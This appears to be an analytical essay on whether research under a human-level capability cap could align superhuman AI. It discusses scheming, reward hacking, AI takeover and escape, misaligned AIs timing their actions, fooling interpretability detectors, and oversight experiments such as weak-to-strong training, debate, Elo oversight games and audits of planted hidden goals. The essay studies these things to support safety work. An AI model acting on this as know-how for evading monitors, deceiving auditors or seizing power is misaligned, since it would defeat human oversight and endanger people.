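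| Overseers who cannot follow the work | Today, if the overseers aren't experts | Work that no expert can follow |
| Seizing power as a live option | Above human level, or at human level with enough copies | What the AI does when it could win |
| Concepts humans lack | Perhaps today, harmlessly | Dangerous ideas that nobody could learn to understand |
| AIs redesigning themselves | Today, with models at most slightly more capable than themselves | Whether good goals survive a jump in ability |

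Researchers already have plenty of reward hacking to study. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the text of three lectures, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings, describes models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people for high scores. Penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and they depend on somebody spotting the cheating. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *agi ruin* (2022) that human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learned to please them perfectly would also learn to exploit those mistakes.

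Interpretability has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky argues that if developers train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they reward it partly for having better thoughts and partly for having bad ones that the detector misses. Carlsmith accepts the danger but thinks it depends on how people use the detector, because checking a finished model with it is very different from training on it.

Scheming is probably a problem to study in human-level systems. Researchers can already build models that hide a goal, but an AI that schemes without being set up to do so needs to understand its own situation well. An expert-level schemer would be roughly as capable as its overseers, so it would be useful to study but would provide poor evidence about schemers much more capable than their overseers.

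Top experts could follow most of what an expert-level AI wrote. Yudkowsky illustrates work beyond human understanding by imagining people in the thirteenth century who are given a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. Under a cap, the closest researchers could get to this situation is putting non-experts in charge of expert-level AIs. The example also illustrates the problem of AIs using concepts that humans lack. At human level, a patient expert could presumably learn any new concept an AI came up with, though nobody has shown this.

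The row about seizing power is the hardest to classify. A single expert-level AI would have little chance of defeating everyone else, but a cap could allow billions of copies. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. In his account, the July attack on Hugging Face unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and did not aim for a complete takeover. If large numbers of copies are enough to win, the most dangerous test could come during the cap, and a government that let the AI workforce multiply to raise M would bring that test closer.

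AIs that redesign themselves are the clearest case of a problem that researchers can't fully observe under a cap. Anthropic's Sonnet model has already helped to retrain a slightly more capable one, so people can study AIs working on AIs, but a cap rules out the large jump in ability that makes this frightening. Yudkowsky compares the jump to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to have as many surviving descendants as possible, but people then developed technology very quickly by evolution's standards, including contraception, which lets them have fewer children.

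### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues for what amounts to a low r. He reasons that developers can't let an AI try to take over the world and then correct it, so they have to train it while it is too weak to win. Its good behaviour must then carry over to a situation it has never been in, where it could win. Some problems will first appear then, and others will return after a patch seemed to have fixed them. If the AI is misaligned at that point, everybody dies and there is no second attempt. He calls this the "first critical try".

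He thinks people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated, fragile component where a very simple one works much better, and he expects the first superintelligence to be full of parts like the fragile one.

Yudkowsky separates a shortage of time from a shortage of retries, and thinks either alone would be extremely dangerous. A cap relieves the shortage of time, but after five more years of research, people would still get only one attempt at something nobody had done before.

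Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in weaker systems. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if researchers meet three conditions: they foresee the problem, produce it in the laboratory, and find a solution there that still works on the stronger systems. Suppose that twenty problems could each be fatal and that researchers meet each condition 90% of the time. They would solve any one problem 73% of the time, but all twenty only 0.2% of the time. If they met each condition 99% of the time, they would solve all twenty 55% of the time. The calculation treats the problems as independent, which is pessimistic, since one good theory might solve many of them at once. Still, it shows why people who agree that research will solve most problems can disagree completely about whether that is enough.

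He also gives a rough way to estimate how many problems appear late. At some point on the way to superintelligence, AIs will start scheming. If we know nothing else and treat scheming as a typical problem in the order of appearance, about half of the others will appear after it. Under a cap set at the point where scheming starts, researchers could not observe that half. But one problem's place in the order is weak evidence. If every position were equally likely, the share still to come could easily be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

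Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who now works at the research nonprofit Resolution, reaches a less extreme conclusion by a similar route. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The figure, which he says isn't precise, reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He wants a pause now because he expects those disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course. If he is right, governments would have to decide when to lift a cap without knowing r.

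Irving explained his technical worry in June, in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He expects a "phase shift" somewhere between human level and superintelligence, and all existing data comes from before it. He remembers arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Amodei, who thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving doubts this partly because of a DeepMind model he worked on around 2022, which answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist statements. After the team also trained it on poetry, it still answered questions politely but would readily write racist poems.

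That story can support either side. Good behaviour failed to carry over to a new kind of task, as Irving says it often will, but the failure was obvious and did little harm, so the team could fix it. He argues more broadly that capability failures and alignment failures differ in this way, because developers can always retry after building a weak model but may not be able to after building a dangerous one.

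### Whether expert-level AIs could do the work

MIRI also doubts that automated researchers would get far with the late problems. Scher and colleagues concede that automating alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than the field is today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble" for two reasons. Early human-level AIs may not be good enough to solve the problems of superintelligence quickly, and AIs that are good enough would be more dangerous to build. The early AIs would also have to be either aligned already or able to do useful work while misaligned, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face.

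The first reason concerns r, because a cap limits the ability of the researchers as well as that of the systems they study. Five years of work by expert-level AIs might produce a lot of sound research but none of the ideas that matter, if those ideas were beyond any top expert. The second reason concerns q, which already has to allow for scheming.

Carlsmith argues that building a trustworthy expert-level AI researcher should be no harder than building a trustworthy superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the researcher first and get its help. He also expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top experts, so somebody would probably have AI researchers that capable before humans lost control. But he allows for the possibility that no amount of expert-level research would be enough, even if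 it led to somewhat smarter AIs along the way. In that case r would be close to zero, and people would have to give up on superintelligence or make human researchers smarter.

### Climbing in small steps

Optimists think the change from safe systems to dangerous ones could be gradual. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, the previous generation can help people check it, and no overseer faces an AI far beyond its own ability. Problems would then grow gradually, with reward hacking getting a little subtler each time, and researchers would see their methods weaken before they failed.

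Carlsmith makes the most direct reply to the first-critical-try argument. He agrees that nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real chance to take over, but he argues that people often predict behaviour in situations they haven't tested. For example, he can be confident before handing Bob a butcher's knife that Bob won't stab him with it. That is true, but much of this confidence comes from the enormous number of people who have held knives near other people, whereas no AI has yet had a real chance to take over. The example is therefore a better argument that predicting an AI's behaviour isn't hopeless than a reason to trust the prediction.

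His other reply is that a new superintelligence might not have an immediate way to take over, in which case researchers could study it directly. Containing an AI should be easier if people only scan its internals and never ask it to do anything. Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter AI could probably escape through any output that people look at. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a scan shows people much less than a conversation does, though that difference would shrink if the AI could arrange its internal states to mislead the scan.

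Much also depends on how patient a misaligned AI would be. If its estimates were accurate, an AI that acted as soon as it saw a 20% chance of success would usually fail and give people evidence of its misalignment, while one that waited for a 95% chance would rarely fail. Yudkowsky expects it to wait while waiting still improves its odds. Under a cap, it would gain less by waiting because its ability would have stopped growing, though it could still hope for more copies and more trust. It might also expect a smarter successor with different goals to replace it once the cap ended, which would be a reason to act early. So a long cap may expose some schemers that a race would not.

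On the small-steps view, the best evidence about the next step comes from taking the last one, so five years under a fixed cap would provide a lot of evidence about one step and none about the others. Someone who holds this view should expect research under a cap to carry over well to the systems just above it, but should also prefer to spend some of the five years raising the cap slowly, as OpenAI's proposal for rising limits would allow.

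### From the sorted list to a number

The sorting turns into an estimate of r once each group of problems has two numbers. One is its share of the sound research, and the other is its carry-over, meaning the fraction of that research that would help with problems specific to superhuman systems. Then

r = the sum, over all groups, of share × carry-over.

All the inputs below are judgements. The three carry-over columns stand roughly for Yudkowsky's view, for someone undecided, and for the small-steps view.

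| Where the problem first appears | Share of sound research | Carry-over, low | Carry-over, middle | Carry-over, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | 60% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Human level | 30% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Only above the overseers' level | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **r** | | **0.09** | **0.29** | **0.59** |

Carry-over for the last group is below 100% even in the high case because nobody could test the work on superhuman systems under a cap. Experiments on substitutes for those systems could raise the carry-over.

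The shares are of finished, sound research and can differ greatly from the shares of staff. If a workforce were split evenly between well-measured faults and open-ended questions, 98% of its sound output would be about well-measured faults, using the earlier values of M and q (30 and 0.8 for well-measured faults, 2 and 0.25 for open-ended questions). If those faults are in today's models and the open-ended questions are about smarter systems, the middle r drops from 0.29 to 0.21. Research on superhuman problems therefore needs far more than its proportional share of staff and chips.

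### What a stronger model adds

Some people who want to halt AI earlier object that a human-level cap would add little alignment research, because researchers could do most of the work it allows on weaker models. Today's models already cheat and lie, and researchers still have much to learn from them. In the interview with Reed, Irving said that people would still be finding better ways to use current models ten years after a halt. He was talking about the economy, but the same could be true of alignment.

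By the table's figures, the middle r would fall from 0.29 to 0.23 if an earlier halt ruled out research on human-level problems and researchers moved that 30% of the effort to the problems of today's models. The low and high values would fall by less than a fifth. The objection is therefore mostly right about the subject matter.

But a strong model can also do research. The agents that tried open-ended research in 2026 produced papers that the graders clearly rejected, and without expert-level AIs the speed-up M would probably stay close to what people manage with today's assistants. On these numbers, most of the advantage of a human-level cap over an earlier one comes from the work done by the models it allows, so MIRI's doubts about trusting that work matter more.

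Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the opposite argument in a 2023 debate about pausing AI. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. She thought little of this work helped, and that progress came later, from work on real language models. She noted that MIRI had since called its own efforts a failure, and said that most people now regard another large theoretical programme, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring a second "winter" in which plausible but false ideas became orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

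Belrose's critics replied that MIRI's theories could also have failed because the problem is very hard, and that training a chatbot to be polite may have little to do with a smarter system's goals. They have a point, since the same history fits both explanations. Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1% to 2%, so she had less reason than Irving to worry about problems that would not show up in polite chatbots.

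Much of Belrose's objection doesn't apply to a human-level cap, because researchers would have strong models to work with. It still applies to problems that appear only above the cap. There, researchers would be in much the same position as the theorists of the 2010s, and with thousands of AIs to help, they could produce plausible false ideas much faster. Those theorists did foresee that AIs might deceive people, long before anyone could run the experiment, so their record is better for spotting problems than for solving them.

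Irving, at Resolution, proposes making the theory mathematical. He wants small experiments and simplified models that capture what changes above human level, and he thinks it would be useful to learn that one family of training methods faces a fundamental obstacle while another doesn't. He thinks AIs are unusually well suited to this work, since they can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. Proofs would also have a much higher q than arguments in prose. Whether the simplified models resemble a real superintelligence would remain a matter of judgement.

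### Evidence that would favour each side

Several of these disagreements lead to predictions that people could test. They could test some before a cap begins, while models are still getting more capable, and some during the cap.

Before each new generation of models, researchers could publish a list of the problems they expect it to bring, then count how many of the problems that appeared were on the list. Consistently good forecasts would support the small-steps view. Yudkowsky would predict surprises, with several problems arriving together after a sharp gain in ability.

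They could also take a fix developed on one generation and apply it unchanged to the next. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' fixes still helped in models up to 4.7 times larger, which is mildly encouraging, though all of those models were small. If fixes became slightly less effective with each generation, people could extrapolate the decline. If they stayed equally effective for a while and then abruptly stopped working, Irving's phase shift would look much more likely. The most worrying result would be a collapse at the point where models overtook their supervisors.

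Failed attempts by AIs to seize power would support the optimists by showing that misaligned AIs sometimes act too early, though they would be bad news in every other way. Having to keep replacing patches because models learn cleverer versions of the same cheat, as Christiano describes, supports the pessimists.

Good behaviour is much weaker evidence than any of these. If there is a 30% chance that an AI is scheming, and a patient schemer would pass a test 95% of the time while an honest AI would always pass, a clean result lowers the chance of scheming only to 0.285/0.985, or 29%. Sixty clean results would lower it to about 2% if the schemer's slips were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because an AI that recognises one test as a test will tend to recognise the others. Passing a single test that schemers fail half the time would lower the chance from 30% to 18%, so a few tests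 that can catch a schemer would be stronger evidence than years of unbroken good behaviour.

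## Studying superhuman alignment on substitutes while capability is capped

Under a human-level cap, researchers have no superhuman system to experiment on, so they have to use proxies, which are systems or experiments that stand in for one. For instance, a small AI model can represent the human supervisor and a larger model the superhuman AI. Every proxy shares some features with the real problem and lacks others, so work on a proxy raises r, the relevant share, only if its results would still hold above the cap.

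### Weak supervisors training stronger models

Developers shape today's chatbots largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated that situation at OpenAI by replacing the human rater with a weaker model. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling on its performance. Their measure is

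performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

This measure works like the share of the gap closed in Chen and colleagues' experiment, except that the top of the scale is the ceiling rather than a perfect score. A student that only copied its supervisor would score zero. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

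| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at GPT-2's level | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the label: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Training through two models of intermediate size |
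| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the unrated answers: 10 to 20 points more |

The last task is the closest to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human supervision will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

The chess result is a small test of the view that people can reach superintelligence in small steps. Each model in the chain labelled data for the next, and the largest students improved a lot. But the same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences. Small steps helped most in chess, where a large gap between supervisor and student had hurt performance, unlike in the other two settings.

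In this proxy, the supervisor makes mistakes that the student could recognise. Burns and colleagues say it is probably too easy in two ways. A superhuman model will be very good at predicting people, so it could easily learn to say whatever its supervisor would say, whereas their larger students were less likely than the smaller ones to repeat a supervisor's errors. Their students were also trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks, and no such text exists for superhuman abilities. In addition, the students had no goals of their own to hide.

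Later work has looked for problems in areas the supervisor can't judge. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises an experiment in which strong models behaved as their weak supervisors expected but misbehaved where the supervisors couldn't evaluate them, and the problem grew with the gap in ability. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) proposes tracking this by counting the errors the strong model makes confidently while its supervisor is unsure. It calls this measure "blind-spot deception", although a confident mistake need not be a lie. A mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective, and warns that training for too long teaches the student its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen this when the gap was large, with the student's accuracy often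 rising and then falling before it had gone through the labels once.

### Non-experts, critics and judges

Another proxy uses real people. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", in which an AI knows more than the people overseeing it but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get correct answers with the AI's help, and the experts check their answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest version, in which people just chatted with an unreliable model. These people did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided.

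Sandwiching reproduces an overseer who can't judge the work without help, but not an AI that is trying to mislead. It also requires someone who can grade the answers. A cap at top-expert level would keep such graders available, because the best human experts could still check an expert-level AI while laypeople acted as overseers.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds an opponent. In their experiment, two debaters revealed parts of an image to help a limited judge classify it. Later results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but did little when the judge could see everything.

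In a test of the harder case, a strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, on a scale that counts right and wrong solutions equally, and made no difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges less often endorsing wrong solutions, the error that most damages q. A single critique produced nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

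Both failures occurred because the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked much less for itself once it could read the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. They treat this rule as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. All their problems also had answers that a program could check.

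The judges in most of these experiments are AIs, which may be poor stand-ins for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges picked the right side 41% of the time before the debates and 58% afterwards, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Random guessing would give 50%, so people went from a little worse than chance to a little better.

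The best method also depends on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step until they agreed. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened two stronger judges' results by 3.7% and 2.8%. Researchers who chose a method by testing it with capable judges would therefore choose the wrong one for judges much weaker than the AIs they oversee. The cooperative method is also riskier if both advisers are scheming, since they are supposed to end up agreeing.

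### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn such experiments into a law. They set up games between an AI trying to get away with something and an AI trying to stop it, then rated both sides with Elo scores, as chess players do. If the schemer's score is *H* and the overseer's is *G*,

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

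Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins 9% of the time. The researchers then plotted each side's score in a game against the model's general ability, as measured by a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbots. The results are for a schemer 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Overseer's success |
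|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping over five simulated months | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest only because a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The trend in debate was more encouraging, since better models made better judges but not more persuasive debaters, although neither side improved much on one of the four sets of questions. In the backdoor game, the schemers gained more from extra ability. The stronger schemers wrote more backdoors that worked but were no better at disguising them.

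These games have a deliberate opponent, which the weak-to-strong experiments lack. But the schemers were told to play a part, and describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than escaping.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what happens when people climb in steps, with each trusted AI overseeing the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In the simplest version of their model, where both sides gain equally from general ability, *a* is the advantage the overseer has when the two are equally capable. A climb of *C* points in *n* equal steps then succeeds with probability

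[1 / (1 + 10^((*C*/*n* − *a*)/400))]^*n*.

The table applies this to a climb of 1,000 points.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One jump | Best number of steps | Chance with that many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 3% | 5 | 25% |
| 800 points | 24% | 6 | 86% |

Small steps help a great deal, but only if overseers already have an advantage over an equally capable AI. Expert-level AIs could oversee others throughout a cap, so researchers could measure that advantage directly and work on increasing it. That makes this work one of the better uses of research labour under a cap, even though the model treats the steps as independent and assumes the trends continue.

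### Systems already beyond people in one field

Some narrow programs are far better than any person at their task. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to learn from one of them, AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers found patterns in its play that human games didn't contain, then extracted candidate concepts from its internal states. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI and it was new to human chess. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four did better afterward.

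The experiment deals with ideas that humans lack, which the other proxies barely touch. Encouragingly, the best players could learn some of these ideas within a fixed study time. However, four players is a tiny sample, and the method may have favoured concepts simple enough to teach. A chess program also has no information about the people studying it and can't gain anything by misleading them.

An AI can be very strong in a narrow field and still have strange weaknesses. In 2023 researchers trained an opponent that regularly beat one of the strongest Go programs by luring it into a kind of position it misjudged, and a strong amateur then learned to do the same. Overseers might likewise find weaknesses in an AI much more capable than they are, but those weaknesses could also cause unexpected accidents.

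Mathematics is a broader proxy. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that it had tried on about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had, soon after publication, a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

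Alignment research badly needs difficult new work that a machine can eventually check, and this collection provides it. Researchers could ask mathematicians or panels of AIs to judge manuscripts before anyone writes the Lean versions, then use those versions to count how many wrong proofs the judges accepted. The errors in those proofs would be the AI's own, unlike the ones that experimenters plant.

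A verified proof can still leave people without an explanation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release sees publication as only the start of a process, because people still need time to understand the work. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group doesn't endorse testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists can't use, and it asked companies to stop. Researchers could use OpenAI's manuscripts to measure how long understanding takes and whether AI explanations shorten it. But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so a correct theorem about honest AI would be no use if its definition of honesty didn't fit real systems.

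Because AI abilities are so uneven, a human-level cap would probably provide many more systems that are superhuman in one field.

### Models with planted goals

Researchers can also build a model with a hidden goal and see whether auditors find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 such models by training Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. For each version, they used two methods of training the model not to confess.

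The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model. It questioned each target, sometimes with special tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools.

| Condition | Share of attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, which has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, averaged over all tools | 51.3% |
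| Hardest type of model, averaged over all tools | 22.2% |

Tools that read a model's internal states did worse than the best questioning tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, they also did worse than conversation alone. Auditors also missed evidence that a tool had given them. When one model cheated on programming tests, a tool found internal features about the format of such tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

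These audits are only moderately informative. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor catches 58% of such models and finds nothing in this one, the chance falls to 15%. If the auditor catches only 22%, it falls to 25%.

Planted goals let researchers study concealment while knowing what is hidden. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves clear traces, which may make their models easier to audit than models that develop bad behaviour on their own. Those models also didn't plan around the audit. Better auditors may do better, though. In an earlier exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective, but in another, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

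Under a cap, researchers could use a target model more capable than the auditor's, and widen the gap until the audits stopped working. They could also let the target study the auditor's methods, which would be a fairer test of whether audits can catch a schemer.

### Testing a proxy before relying on it

Researchers can decide how far to trust a proxy by checking its predictions. Suppose developers have released five generations of a model. Researchers can hide the fifth generation's results, fit a trend to the first four, write down a forecast with a range of error, and compare it with the hidden results. When a sixth generation arrives, they can repeat the test with a forecast that nobody could have tuned to the answer. A useful proxy should predict better than assuming that the next result will match the last one.

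Researchers should also forecast which method will work best, since they will have to choose one. Testing only on small models could lead them to drop the method that matters most at larger scale. Burns and colleagues found that rewarding confidence did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, but with the largest student and smallest supervisor it raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

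The opposite mistake happened at Anthropic, where Wen and colleagues had AI agents work on the same weak-to-strong problem. One of the agents' better ideas recovered 78% of the gap between two small models, with half a billion and four billion weights. When the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, having tried only a simple way of asking it. Whatever the cause, a forecast based on the small models would have been badly wrong.

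Some trends come from the way they were measured. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined detectors that look for deception in a model's internal states. These detectors seemed to work less well on bigger models, but further experiments on models with 4 and 27 billion weights showed that the pattern came from how the researchers had tested the detectors. Extrapolating the trend would have made people too pessimistic.

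These examples aren't a fair sample, because surprising failures get more attention than forecasts that came true. Chen and colleagues' fixes for known faults, for example, carried over to somewhat larger models. A proper record would need dozens of forecasts published in advance. Expert-level AIs could produce them easily, since most of the experiments have clear scores.

### Forecasting past the cap

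Under a cap, researchers could test weak supervisors on models up to expert level, but they could not run the most important test, which is whether experts can supervise a model smarter than they are. The usual workaround is to reproduce that gap in ability at a lower level. If high-school students can keep an expert-level AI honest, perhaps experts could do the same for an AI equally far above them.

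That works only if the gap determines the result, which it does in the Elo model when both sides gain equally from extra ability. Suppose instead that each extra point of general ability adds a full point to a schemer's skill but half a point to an overseer's, and that the two are evenly matched across some gap today. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the gap stays the same, but the schemer's skill ends up 200 points above the overseer's, and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. After a gain of 800 points, it is 9%. Researchers can test for this below the cap by checking whether the same gap gives the same result between weak models as between stronger ones.

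Even a stable trend becomes uncertain quickly outside the range of the data. For a straight line fitted to *n* results, the standard error of a forecast at point *x* is

*s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where *s* is how far results typically scatter around the line and x̄ is the average position of the data. With five evenly spaced generations and a scatter of five points, the 95% range is about ±23 points for the next generation, ±31 for the third one after the cap and ±39 for the fifth. On a scale from 0 to 100, a range of ±39 is almost no forecast at all. Ten generations of data would narrow the range for the next one to about ±14.

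The formula also assumes that the line stays straight. Engels and colleagues tested language models on a simple counting game. Performance was flat while models were too weak to play well, then improved steadily, then went flat again once models had found the perfect strategy. You could not predict the second flat stretch from data on the middle stretch alone. Irving's phase shift would be a more dangerous departure from the straight line.

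For these reasons, if the proxies had a good record, people could safely extrapolate one small step above a cap, but probably not five. Raising the cap slightly near the end of its term would test the forecasts, though the new model could do harm. If the forecasts failed, governments would find out from a model only a little smarter than its overseers.

### How proxies change r

The middle estimate of r so far is 0.29. It assumes that 60% of the sound research deals with problems in today's models and that a fifth of that work carries over to superhuman systems. Suppose researchers move half of this work, or 30% of the total, to proxy experiments. If a fraction *v* of the proxy work carries over, then

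r = 0.23 + 0.3 × *v*.

Proxies therefore improve the estimate only if *v* is above 20%. A rough value for *v* is

*v* = *u* × *s*^*k*,

where *k* is now the number of generations between the cap and the system people want to align, *s* is the chance that the proxies' forecasts hold at each generation, and *u* is the share of the work that would help if they all held. With *u* at 0.8:

| Chance that forecasts hold at each step | r, one step above the cap | r, three steps | r, five steps |
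|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Nobody has a record from which to calculate *s*. If researchers published ten forecasts and eight held, the small-sample formula used for the agents' success rate would give (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. That estimate would apply to steps below the cap, and steps above it are probably less predictable.

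With 70% and three steps, the middle estimate of r is 0.31, barely more than without proxies. On the pessimistic view, with 50% and five steps, r falls from 0.09 to about 0.08, because the proxy work would help even less than the research it replaced. On the small-steps view, with 90% and one step, r rises from 0.59 to 0.66. Proxies therefore widen the disagreement at first, but a few years of published forecasts would show which value of *s* is nearer the truth, and most of that work could start before a cap does.

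## Converting research progress into lower risk

Useful field-years, those left after the cuts for q and r, matter only if they lower the chance of catastrophe. People who agree on every factor so far can still disagree about how much they would lower it. One person might think that ten useful field-years would halve the risk, and another that they would change nothing because the hardest problem would remain unsolved.

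### Three possible shapes

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is 50% without a cap. Research could lower it in at least three ways.

- **Steady proportional decline.** Every ten useful field-years halve whatever risk remains.
- **Diminishing returns.** Ten useful field-years halve the risk, but the next halving takes 20 and the one after that takes 40.
- **A threshold.** There are three fatal problems, each of which takes ten useful field-years to solve, and solving one or two of them makes nobody safer. Solving all three lowers the risk to 5%.

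| Useful field-years | Steady decline | Diminishing returns | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 13% | 17% | 50% |
| 30 | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

A cap that yields ten useful field-years of research achieves half the possible risk reduction under either of the first two shapes and none under the third, the threshold. A cap that yields 30 reduces risk most under the threshold.

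In practice nobody would know where the threshold was. If the work needed were equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 60 field-years, each extra field-year would lower the expected risk by the same 0.75 points. Expected risk would then fall steadily instead of dropping all at once at the threshold, so even a short cap would have some value.

Diminishing returns in this sense are separate from falling returns to research effort, which concern how much knowledge a field-year produces. Someone who has already reduced the field-years because ideas are getting harder to find would double-count that effect by also choosing a flatter risk curve for the same reason.

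### Several problems at once

In a more realistic version of the threshold, research gradually raises the chance of solving each problem, but success requires solving all of them. One commenter illustrated this in an online exchange with the philosopher Will MacAskill. In the commenter's example, the chance of solving one problem after *x* units of extra time is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10), and the chance of solving four independent problems is that number to the fourth power.

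| Extra time | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second ten units add half as much as the first ten. With four problems, the second ten add slightly more than the first (27 points against 25), so the benefit of a pause grows faster than its length, at least for a while.

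This effect has a limit. If *N* problems each have the same chance of remaining unsolved, and work reduces that chance at a constant percentage rate, the value of extra work rises until the chance falls to 1/*N*, then declines. With four or more problems, this turning point comes when the overall chance of success is between 32% and 37%. Someone who thinks success is more likely than not should therefore expect diminishing returns even if there are many problems, while someone who thinks it very unlikely should expect the first few years of a cap to do little and later ones to do more.

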